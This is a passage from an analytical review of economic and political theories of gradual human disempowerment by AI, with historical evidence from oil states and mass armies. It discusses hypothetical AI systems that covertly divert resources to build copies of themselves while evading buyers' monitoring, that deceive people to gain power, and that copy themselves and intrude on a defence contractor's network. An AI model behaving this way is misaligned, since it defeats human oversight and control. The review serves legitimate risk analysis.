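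Two of these assumptions exaggerate the danger. People in rich countries don't multiply until they reach subsistence, so people who owned the land would probably get richer instead of more numerous. The warning still applies to people without land, because nobody can live below subsistence for long, whatever the birth rate. Half of output is also far too large a share for land. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. With a = 0.05, the same machines could multiply output about 100 billion times before land became the limit. That number shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that competition for land could come very late. Trammell and Patel expect the share to stay low for a long time and then approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

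It is also unclear which resource would be scarce. In a recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck of the Malthusian age, which made landowners powerful, and labour as the bottleneck since the Industrial Revolution, which made workers valuable. He suggests energy or rare earths might come next but sees no obvious candidate, so anyone who wanted to own the next scarce resource would have to guess what it will be.

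### Three ways for people to survive

Korinek then lets the productivity of machines grow without limit in an economy with many goods. Human wages and the human population fall to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- **People own everything scarce.** AI systems have no property rights and receive only their upkeep.
- **Machines don't want what people need.** None of the fixed resources that go into human consumption is valuable to them.
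- **Machines need people.** Human labour is essential for at least one good that machines can't do without.

People meet the last condition today, but AI developers are trying to change that. The condition about resources looks hard to satisfy as long as people and data centres both use electricity. The remaining condition is ownership. Korinek thinks people might lose some of it without any change in the law, because a sufficiently intelligent machine could extract more than its upkeep from its owners, much as managers do from shareholders. He regards technology companies as early examples, since they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. According to an article from the Darden School of Business, where he held a post, such firms spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018.

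His September 2018 slides list three policies. Governments could pay everyone a subsistence income, which technology might make cheaper. They could create a "human reservation", meaning restricted property rights for people, presumably over land that they could use but not sell. Or they could steer technological progress.

A fixed payment is the weakest of these, because people living on it would be bidding against machines that got richer every year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that a basic income must be indexed to capital income and funded by taxing it. Their alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income. They insist that people must not be able to sell these holdings. The table suggests that a reservation would need the same rule, because giving people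 5/9 of the land means losing a quarter of the output that machines could produce with all of it, so somebody would always be offering to buy their land.

### Machines that favour their own kind

In Korinek's model, people die out because machines own the land. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) finds that people also die out in a model economy where they own everything and can unplug any machine.

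Each firm in their model has one machine, which wears out, and buys electricity, whose total supply is fixed. The firm decides how much electricity to use. The machine's software determines how the output is split between new machines and goods for people, and it copies itself onto every machine it builds. Efficient software builds exactly one replacement and uses the rest of the electricity to make goods. A copying error could produce a variant that builds slightly more than one replacement.

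If buyers can read the software, the market can stop the variant from spreading further. Buyers pay nothing for the variant's surplus machines, so a firm that runs it at full power loses money and cuts the variant's electricity. This works only if prices are suitable. If every machine sold for the same price, the variant would spread even though everyone could recognise it.

If nobody can tell machines apart, a machine variant that produces fewer goods for people gets as much electricity as the others and multiplies faster. Such a variant can therefore spread in any economy that still produces goods for people. The only stable outcome is one where machines build only machines and humans consume nothing.

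In the intermediate case, buyers see a slightly inaccurate reading of how many machines the seller's machine built. Ely and Szentes prove the surprising result that zero consumption is still the only stable outcome, however small the inaccuracy. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 either way and large errors are rarer than small ones. An efficient machine builds 1 replacement, so its reading never exceeds 1.1. A variant that builds 1.01 will give a reading above 1.1 about once in 200 times. Even if people destroy everything it has built whenever this happens, its population still grows by about 0.5% per generation. Halving the excess halves the advantage but cuts the risk to a quarter, so a variant with a small enough excess always outgrows the efficient machine.

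The proof establishes where the economy ends up but not how soon. With these numbers, a variant that began as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as the original. If readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-growing variant would need about 276,000 generations. Generations of software can be short, but these machines also have to build hardware, which could make each generation longer.

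The result also depends on how errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the extremes. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same variant would exceed the limit one time in 20 and would shrink by 4% per generation. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading, and they treat it as efficient if an efficient machine could have given that reading. A buyer who averaged 100 readings from one line of machines would know the line's true rate to within about 0.004, so an excess of 0.01 would look suspicious. Smaller excesses would take more readings to detect, and someone would have to record which machine built which.

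A more basic assumption is that software installs itself on whatever it builds. Chip makers today don't choose the programs that run on their chips. If people installed an approved master copy on each new machine, an error in one machine's software would not be copied to the machines it builds. Ely and Szentes suggest that using AI to train AI is a less literal case of self-copying. In that case, however, people still choose which systems to keep.

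Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that human choice doesn't remove the danger, because firms choose whatever keeps them competitive rather than whatever is safest. By that reasoning, nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection. Hendrycks is right that competition selects, but it selects for usefulness to paying customers, and an AI that diverted resources to its own copies would be less useful. Such an AI would spread only if customers couldn't detect the diversion, so the danger depends on how well people can monitor their machines.

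Consumption would probably not fall to zero either. At that point in the model, electricity is free and its human owners keep supplying it because they have no other use for it, but real owners could heat their homes with it. The argument is more convincing about a slow drift of resources towards machines, which owners might not notice while they were still comfortable.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) describes the opposite ideal, an automated economy in which every adjustment must serve human consumption, weighted by price. Machines would count only as a means of production. But a person with no money would have no influence, so this economy also depends on who owns what.

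### Scarce goods and separate economies

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, questions whether automation must enrich landowners. People in Song's model spend money on an automated good, a scarce good and everything else. Suppose they have $100 besides what they earn in rent, and spend equal amounts on the scarce good and everything else. Scarcity rent then equals $100 minus spending on the automated good. If automation makes that good so cheap that spending on it falls from $40 to $10, rent rises from $60 to $90. But if people buy so much more at the lower price that their spending on it rises to $60, rent falls to $40.

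In this case, a buyer's share of the scarce good is the average of their share of the scarce asset and their share of purchasing power from other sources. Song doesn't apply this formula to machines, but it would also work if they were buyers. If people owned all the land but had only 5% of the other purchasing power, they would get 52.5% of the land's output. If they owned no land, they would get 2.5%.

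Song tests the formulas in simulations, not on data. In one result, a fixed stock of chips earns almost nothing when demand for what computers produce stops growing and each chip keeps doing more. Owners who hope to live on the rent from computers would keep earning it only if computing capacity still limits what people can get. Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to go to hardware, including computers and robots, but they assume that hardware remains the bottleneck.

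*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents pass around a fixed stock of money. Each permanently chooses what fraction of its money to spend with each seller, including itself, and cares only about what it gets in the long run. If two agents spend everything with each other, each holds half the money on average. If one bought only its own products while the other kept buying from it, it would end up with all the money. It therefore does better to trade only if the other's products are worth at least twice as much per dollar as its own.

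Suppose there are two superintelligent agents and two people, and either AI gives any buyer more for a dollar than either person can. The AIs never buy from people, so money that people spend on AI products never comes back. Anyone who kept buying them would run out of money, so in every equilibrium the two groups don't trade with each other, and superintelligence adds nothing to human welfare.

This result depends heavily on what the model leaves out. The model fixes the value of a dollar's worth of each seller's products, so people can't make themselves worth hiring to the AIs by cutting their prices. Countries that are less productive at everything still export because their prices can adjust. The model also assumes that people own nothing the AIs must pay for. A single human landlord with an AI tenant would bring money back to people, and rent supplies three-quarters of human income in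 the second row of Korinek's table.

If AI really were useless in this sense, people would be no worse off than before, since they would go on trading with one another. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar "dual" economy, in which AI systems keep their own earnings and invest them alongside people. People's share falls towards zero even though the AIs respect human property. But Growiec and colleagues expect that the two economies could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, because both are on the same planet.

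### Would owning capital protect people?

Trammell and Patel think that most people would be in trouble even if human owners kept everything. They argue that as capital accumulated in the past, its returns fell and wages rose, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Once robots can swing the hammers, this stops, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

Capital is spread much less evenly than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public shares at over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their homes, which contribute nothing to producing robots.

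Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, discusses a version of the argument in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and the distribution stays the same. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. They propose a progressive tax on capital, which would have to be worldwide because fast growth makes capital easier to move. An investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one if the interest rate is 5%, but less than a year if it is 100%.

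Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that the winners might not be human, even if humans own most of the capital at first. His main analogy is the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but had become a minor force within 200 years. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, earned far more than farmland and mostly made newcomers rich. Millidge thinks Hanson's advice to hold a broad mix of assets would not have helped much, because even today nobody can buy a share in every start-up. He also shares Hanson's doubt about how much shareholders control, and expects them to control even less when AI systems run the companies and understand them far better than shareholders do.

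The central claim is that unless human owners capture all the value their capital creates, independent AI systems will accumulate capital of their own, and it will compound. Millidge says that even a 1% leak eventually dilutes the original owners. That is true, but the extent of the dilution depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose that people initially own everything and the economy then grows a thousandfold. If 1% of the return on human-owned capital leaks to AI systems, which reinvest everything, people end up owning about 93%. If half of it leaks, they end up owning about 3%, though they are still about 32 times as rich as when they started. Millidge thinks that incumbents have usually captured less than half of the value, and accepts that the disempowerment might be only relative.

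Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* debated the analogy. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that people notice the families that survived and forget the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Nobody had figures for what became of a typical landowner, so both cases are weak.

A better objection is that aristocrats faced competitors who worked for themselves. One commenter argued that if people learn to make AI systems that are fully loyal and as capable as any others, it would be as though a matching share of the industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocracy. People would then lose almost no wealth to AI. Millidge partly agrees, and wants to prevent people from creating AI systems that can support and copy themselves independently. But loyal AI, like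 Caplan's docile ems, would serve its owners, so the problem Trammell and Patel raise would remain. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a society with a permanent ruling caste, whose members would have less reason to care about everyone else.

Others doubt that property would survive. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to imagine both AI that can do everything and stable property law. A LessWrong commenter asked why a very powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism wouldn't abolish it. Another replied that armies and police forces might build powerful AI to defend the existing system.

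## Theories of how institutions stop depending on people

Property is only as safe as the courts, police and armies that protect it. Kulveit and colleagues ask why such institutions serve ordinary people at all, and whether they would go on doing so if machines ran them. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
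2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
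5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Explicit steering is deliberate, as when people vote, boycott a company, give to a cause or go on strike. Implicit steering happens without anybody intending it. A government that needs engineers builds schools, a clerk quietly declines to apply an absurd rule, and a general hesitates to give an order that soldiers might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit steering because nobody has seen a society without it.

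The two kinds are less separate than they look, because strikes and boycotts, though deliberate, also lose their force once nobody needs people's work and people no longer earn wages. Voting is the important exception, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter is useful to anyone.

Culture also has a built-in limit, because a belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a harmful belief could survive even if it ruined the people who held it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, calls this a great point.

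### A state that replaces its people

Imagine a democracy where AI takes over most work. Wages and the taxes on them shrink, while AI companies' profits grow. In the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Suppose that in this democracy they reach 70%. The finance ministry would worry less about citizens' health and skills than about how well a few companies are doing, much as some oil states worry about oil.

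In this scenario, the government also replaces its officials with AI systems, which work all night, take no bribes and build no rival centres of power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the benefits could be large, including less crime and better public services. But the government loses the clerks who ignored absurd rules. Ministers ask AI systems what the law should say and eventually how to interpret existing law, and anyone who wants to review the answers needs another AI system.

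Then the government automates its police and army. A government that relies on human forces can't badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, and the soldiers can refuse an order. Machines remove both restraints, and they may also detect a protest before it gathers.

The AI companies lobby for weaker rules, as tobacco companies did for decades. Parliament listens because the AI companies now pay for most of the government's budget. Nobody has planned to seize power, and no AI has disobeyed anyone.

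Suppose parliament responds to the fall in wages by taxing the companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The income relieves poverty, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and giving voters more direct control over the state also gives more control to whoever shapes their opinions.

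This account of how citizens could lose leverage is persuasive, but a government that doesn't need its citizens for anything else must still win their votes, provided that elections are honest. Elections stay honest partly through implicit steering, because a president who loses and refuses to leave needs thousands of officials and soldiers to go along with it. If machines do those jobs, the president may need only control of the machines. However, a country could automate its tax office and still have people count votes, sit as judges and command troops. Keeping people in those jobs would be somewhat slower and more expensive, but the theory doesn't show that every government would therefore replace them.

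### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine make a narrower argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces labour removes the financial reason and weakens the political one. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because AI doesn't run out and can also replace the workers and soldiers an oil state still has to hire.

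The claim is about incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that educating a child costs the state $100,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets $150,000 back. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $50,000, the state gets back only $15,000, much less than it spent. Drago and Laine use this kind of reasoning against the idea that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Even if parents still want human teachers, the state would have no financial reason to pay for them.

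But AI might also make the state richer. If it became four times richer, the same schools would take a quarter of their former share of the budget. The government would have one less reason to educate children, but it could more easily afford to. Pensions suggest that the political reason can be enough by itself. Retired people will not repay what they receive through future work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. In a working democracy, then, the curse takes hold only if votes also lose their influence.

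Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and governments have a great deal of inertia, so incentives don't settle everything. But they argue that competition between states limits how long a government can resist those incentives. They borrow a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which only sufficiently strong states survive. For example, a new technology might make two new kinds of society possible. One scores 9 for its people's welfare and 6 for strength, and the other scores 3 and 10. If states of the second kind spread until survival requires a strength of 8, a society of the first kind could still be built but would not survive, even though its people would be better off.

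The harsher the competition, the better this describes the world. Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948. A rich country that spent some of its AI revenue on its citizens would grow more slowly than a ruthless rival, but slower growth would be fatal only if the rival attacked or took away something the country couldn't do without.

Drago and Laine propose two main ways to keep institutions serving people. A country can build trustworthy institutions before the money from AI arrives, as Norway did before it found oil, or it can develop technology that keeps people economically useful. The first seems more likely to last, because technology that makes people useful now may only delay their replacement.

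### Why firms would stop checking

Neither theory explains which decisions people would give up first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest that it depends on the cost of checking. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any mental work a person can.) In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker. It has a person check the result only if the check costs less than the firm will spend on it. The cost of a check is

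c = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes for mistakes to show and S is the stock of human experience. More computing power makes the work itself cheaper, but it doesn't appear in this formula.

Suppose firms can afford to check any task whose mistakes show within two years, and that tasks are spread evenly between those whose mistakes show at once and those whose mistakes take four years to show. Firms can then afford to check half of all tasks. If machines do half of the tasks, and these are just as easy to check as the rest, a quarter of all work is automated and unchecked. Once machines do all the tasks, half of all work is unchecked. If human experience has also halved by then, so that firms can afford to check only tasks whose mistakes show within one year, three-quarters of all work is unchecked.

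Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because people acquire it by doing routine work, which firms automate first. In their model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. The remaining experts also help replace themselves, because every correction they make becomes training data. Firms could have AI check AI, which is much cheaper, but a checker trained on similar data is likely to miss the same mistakes.

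A firm can profit from skipping a check that society needs. Suppose the check costs $30 and removes a 1% chance of $10,000 in damage, so it prevents $100 of damage on average. If the firm would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, checking saves it just $20, so it doesn't check. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour laws that make firms pay for all the harm their AI systems cause. Such laws would help in this example, but one of their own cases shows the limits of this approach. Zillow, an American property company, already had every reason to be careful with its pricing algorithm, because the risk built up on its own balance sheet. The algorithm still overvalued homes, and Zillow's home-buying business collapsed in 2021.

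The model implies that once machines could do strategy well enough to tempt firms, people might lose oversight of it sooner than oversight of bookkeeping. Strategy is among the most expensive work to check, because a merger or an alliance can take years to prove good or bad. The simple version of the model exaggerates this risk by giving every task the same checking budget, when a board will pay far more to examine a merger than an invoice.

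People may also lose ground before any machine works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that they will first have to compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members mostly relay the assistant's suggestions, the work may reflect human values less and less even though a person's name is on it.

### Selection and domestication

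Competition might also change the character of AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and those with certain traits leave more descendants. AI models differ, new versions inherit much from old ones, and companies abandon models that lose to competitors. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects the most successful AI systems to deceive people and gain power.

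Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI meets the three conditions, but they point out that dogs do too. Breeders chose which dogs would reproduce, and most dogs are gentle with people. They argue that selection produces selfishness by default only when it is blind. Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine* that the test of domestication is who controls reproduction, and that people still decide which AI models to build and release. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers borrow ideas from rival models and redesign whole systems at once, so AI doesn't develop through the small inherited changes that natural selection works on.

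Boudry also denies that fierce competition must produce dangerous products. He argues that airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it, and that even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

The reply undercuts Hendrycks's claim that competition leads to selfishness, at least while people choose with care. But Darwin, whom Boudry quotes, wrote that breeders "can act only on external and visible characters." In Ely and Szentes's model, machines that build slightly too many copies spread because buyers can't measure them exactly, so even a small hidden difference can be enough for a trait to spread. Air crashes are obvious, but an AI system's faults may stay hidden for years, especially if firms cut back on checking.

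The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, uses the word for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers. That manager might be doing exactly what its owner wants, like a guard dog that bites a stranger. So domestication is a good answer to the fear that AI will develop a will of its own, but it doesn't answer the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which depends only on machines being obedient and institutions preferring them to people.

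Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only if highly intelligent AI systems "went feral", meaning that they competed and reproduced without human supervision. Such systems could gravely endanger society. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still considers evolution a more serious worry than the better-known argument that any sufficiently intelligent machine would protect itself because survival helps with almost any goal.

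### What if people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these theories are implausible because people in them lose their influence with little resistance. Jedlička criticizes both the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, in which many lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. According to Jedlička, both include only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and omit negative feedback, in which a change provokes resistance that slows or reverses it.

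Jedlička's first reason to expect resistance is that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it.

Beliefs can then turn into organised movements. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Early signs include strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. The people who now stand to lose work are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

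People could also be divided over AI in their private lives. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and will resist it, a reaction psychologists call reactance.

Countries will also differ. The European Union has strict AI law and strong protection for workers, China's ruling party keeps tight control of the technology, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. Early decisions can be hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks, so Jedlička expects these differences to last. This view contradicts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global.

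Jedlička's own concept, the "social singularity", is the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. This could happen before such AI exists. A forecast of disempowerment might even alarm people early enough for them to prevent it.

The critique challenges the inference that if institutions drift, people can't bring them back. Sienicki and Sienicki make this inference explicit, arguing that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A revolt that could still succeed would be one such means.

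Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that economic, political and cultural pressures each weaken resistance to the others. They also expect AI-equipped police to be able to stop an uprising, though Jedlička rightly treats this as an assumption. But strikes and mutinies work best while employers and governments still need people, which is also when most people are comfortable and have the least reason to take the risk. Even if some countries hold back, Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least say.

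Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest erupted, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that societies that have corrected themselves before may not be able to do so against a superior intelligence. The critique therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence, and some of the alternatives are violent.

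### An AI loyal to each person

Another objection is that people may keep their influence even though institutions will need them less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the disempowerment story depend either on AI that pursues its own aims or on a few people taking power from the rest. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI, it could invest for them, explain new laws and warn them when they were losing influence. This challenges the third of the six claims, because people could keep steering institutions through their AI systems even if they did little of the thinking themselves.

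Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. Their list of remedies includes AI delegates to speak for people and keep pace with other machines. But when the objection came up in online discussion, a co-author replied that a government's AI would serve the government as an institution, not any person in it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say over them. The critic asked why the people in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's instructions. Another participant pointed out that English kings did notice they were losing power, since Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded.

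A further reply was that any failure of the state to protect property would do more harm once wages had gone, however well people had managed their investments. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live on investments and lose them may have nothing. Another author argued that people might see the danger and accept it anyway. Somebody might agree to be rich for a century and let an AI take over afterwards, and if enough people made such bargains, those who refused would fall behind.

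A loyal AI would help people understand and use the power they have. It would do less for people who have none, just as even a brilliant lawyer can do little for a client with nothing to offer and no court to appeal to. The objection is therefore strongest while most people still own something and can vote in honest elections. Loyal advisers would also need to help people act together, but an AI trained never to help undermine a government might decline to assist even if it recognised that the government needed drastic reform.

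### Should AI systems own property?

Lawmakers can influence some of this directly, because they decide who may own things. A company can hold property, make contracts and appear in court even though it isn't human, and lawmakers could grant or deny AI systems similar powers.

Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy. A full ban would prevent AI systems from legally building up wealth, but people could still let AI decide how to use the money they own. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human, and a board that approved whatever its AI proposed would comply. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

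Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. They start from the problem that courts can't punish an AI they can't identify. They imagine a householder who asks an AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Months later, federal agents arrive because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which one.

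Every action of an A-corp would carry a secure digital certificate traceable to a human owner, and businesses would have to check it, much as banks check their customers' identities. If the A-corp did harm, it would pay from its own assets, so the AI systems running it would have a reason to obey the law if they wanted those assets for their own goals.

A-corps would make AI easier to sue, tax and regulate than simply refusing it personhood would, but they would also give AI systems a lawful way to gather resources. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. For other kinds of disempowerment, they rely on people's power to vote and regulate. This is a weak reply to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that voting and regulation would keep working once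 the state no longer needed its citizens.

Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving those whose AI managers guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. This is fairly close to the competition that Boudry and Friederich warn about, although a human owner could still close an A-corp down. The owner of a profitable A-corp might not want to. Arbel and colleagues suggest that such an owner might even pay the AI systems a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals, and those payments could accumulate.

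A legislature could combine the two proposals by requiring the certificates and making A-corps pay for the harm they do, but forbidding AI systems to spend anything on goals of their own. The AI systems would then have less to lose from a fine, though their human owners would still have plenty to lose.

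## Historical evidence on states that need their people less

Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments treat people well largely because they need them, as do Drago and Laine in their argument about the intelligence curse. Being useful isn't enough to get people rights, since enslaved people were indispensable to plantation owners and had none. A more plausible version is that people gain rights when they can refuse to be useful, by withholding taxes or military service, or when they can threaten to revolt. History allows partial tests of this, because some governments found sources of money other than their people, some stopped needing huge armies, and some had more reason than others to fear a revolution.

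### Oil money

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil helps autocrats stay in power. A rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people, can keep taxes low and spend the oil money on jobs and favours for its supporters. Much of the early evidence came from comparing oil states with other countries, but oil states might be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history before oil.

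Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared 163 countries with their own past, using data from 1800 to 2006 that score each country's democracy from 0 to 100. Once they removed permanent differences between countries, the supposed harm of resource income to democracy disappeared, and more oil income went with more democracy, if anything. They also graphed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in eight of them and to rise with it in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

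Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found two problems. The first is that the graphs have no comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but they fell behind countries without oil, which moved much further towards democracy in the same years.

The other problem is that few governments had much oil money to spend during most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

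The oil curse reappeared when Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times if the dividing line is $500. In one of their regressions, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point over five years. With the change set at 1984 instead of 1980, the drop was 4.7 points.

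These effects are modest, given an average score of about 46, and the estimate is imprecise, since it grows nearly fivefold when the break date moves by four years. The direction of the effect is more certain because it holds for every break date Andersen and Ross tried from the early 1980s to 1990. They admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

They also think the regressions understate the effect, because other research finds that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. This matters a great deal for the analogy with AI, because the theories of disempowerment are mostly about existing democracies, and on this evidence oil money doesn't usually destroy those. But the point is not settled. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel 2026), a review of what made modern democracy possible, cites research in which oil-based economies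 that tried democracy were more likely than others to slide back.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse, and *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) lists it with Botswana among the successes. Norway had universal suffrage more than half a century before it found oil. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates are rich too, but hereditary rulers make the important decisions, as they did before the oil money came. In these cases at least, oil seems to have preserved the kind of government that already existed.

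In *Position*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose citizens get free schooling and health care. Some Saudis and Omanis are poor, but the typical citizen is far from abject poverty. Poverty is widespread in Venezuela, so states that depend on oil can have very different standards of living.

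The mistake matters because it treats two losses that can happen separately as one. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little political voice but live in considerable comfort, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Von Knebel suggests that rulers who no longer needed their people might still provide for them in this way to consolidate power, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because they would be popular.

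But rulers can also withhold benefits. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreign workers, who do most of the work and have far fewer rights than citizens. The people the economy needs most are treated worst, contrary to the simple theory that states treat people better the more they need them. Citizenship seems to matter more than usefulness there, perhaps because discontented citizens are more dangerous to a ruling family than discontented migrants, whom it can deport.

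Norway is less reassuring than it looks, because most Norwegian adults work and pay substantial taxes, so the government has never been able to ignore them. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can add oil money to its other income and remain a democracy, but nobody knows whether it would remain one if oil were its only income. The two cases also differ in so many ways besides their institutions that comparing them can illustrate a theory but hardly test it.

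### Armies of millions

For most of history, the size of an army depended on how much food it could find. Soldiers mostly had to live off the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways could bring food and ammunition from far away, and the telegraph let generals command armies of that size. Much later, guided missiles let governments destroy distant targets with few soldiers.

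Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this account on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war, and controlled for permanent differences between the countries. Wartime armies were about two million men larger after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war. The share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6% in the 18th century, rose by 2.1 percentage points. After 1970, around when cruise missiles became effective, the share fell back to roughly its pre-railway level. There was no significant jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army.

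The evidence is better for the rise of mass armies than for their decline. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and countries that bought missiles may have wanted smaller armies anyway. The two world wars also account for most of the peak in army size. Still, governments clearly needed millions of recruits for about a century and need far fewer now.

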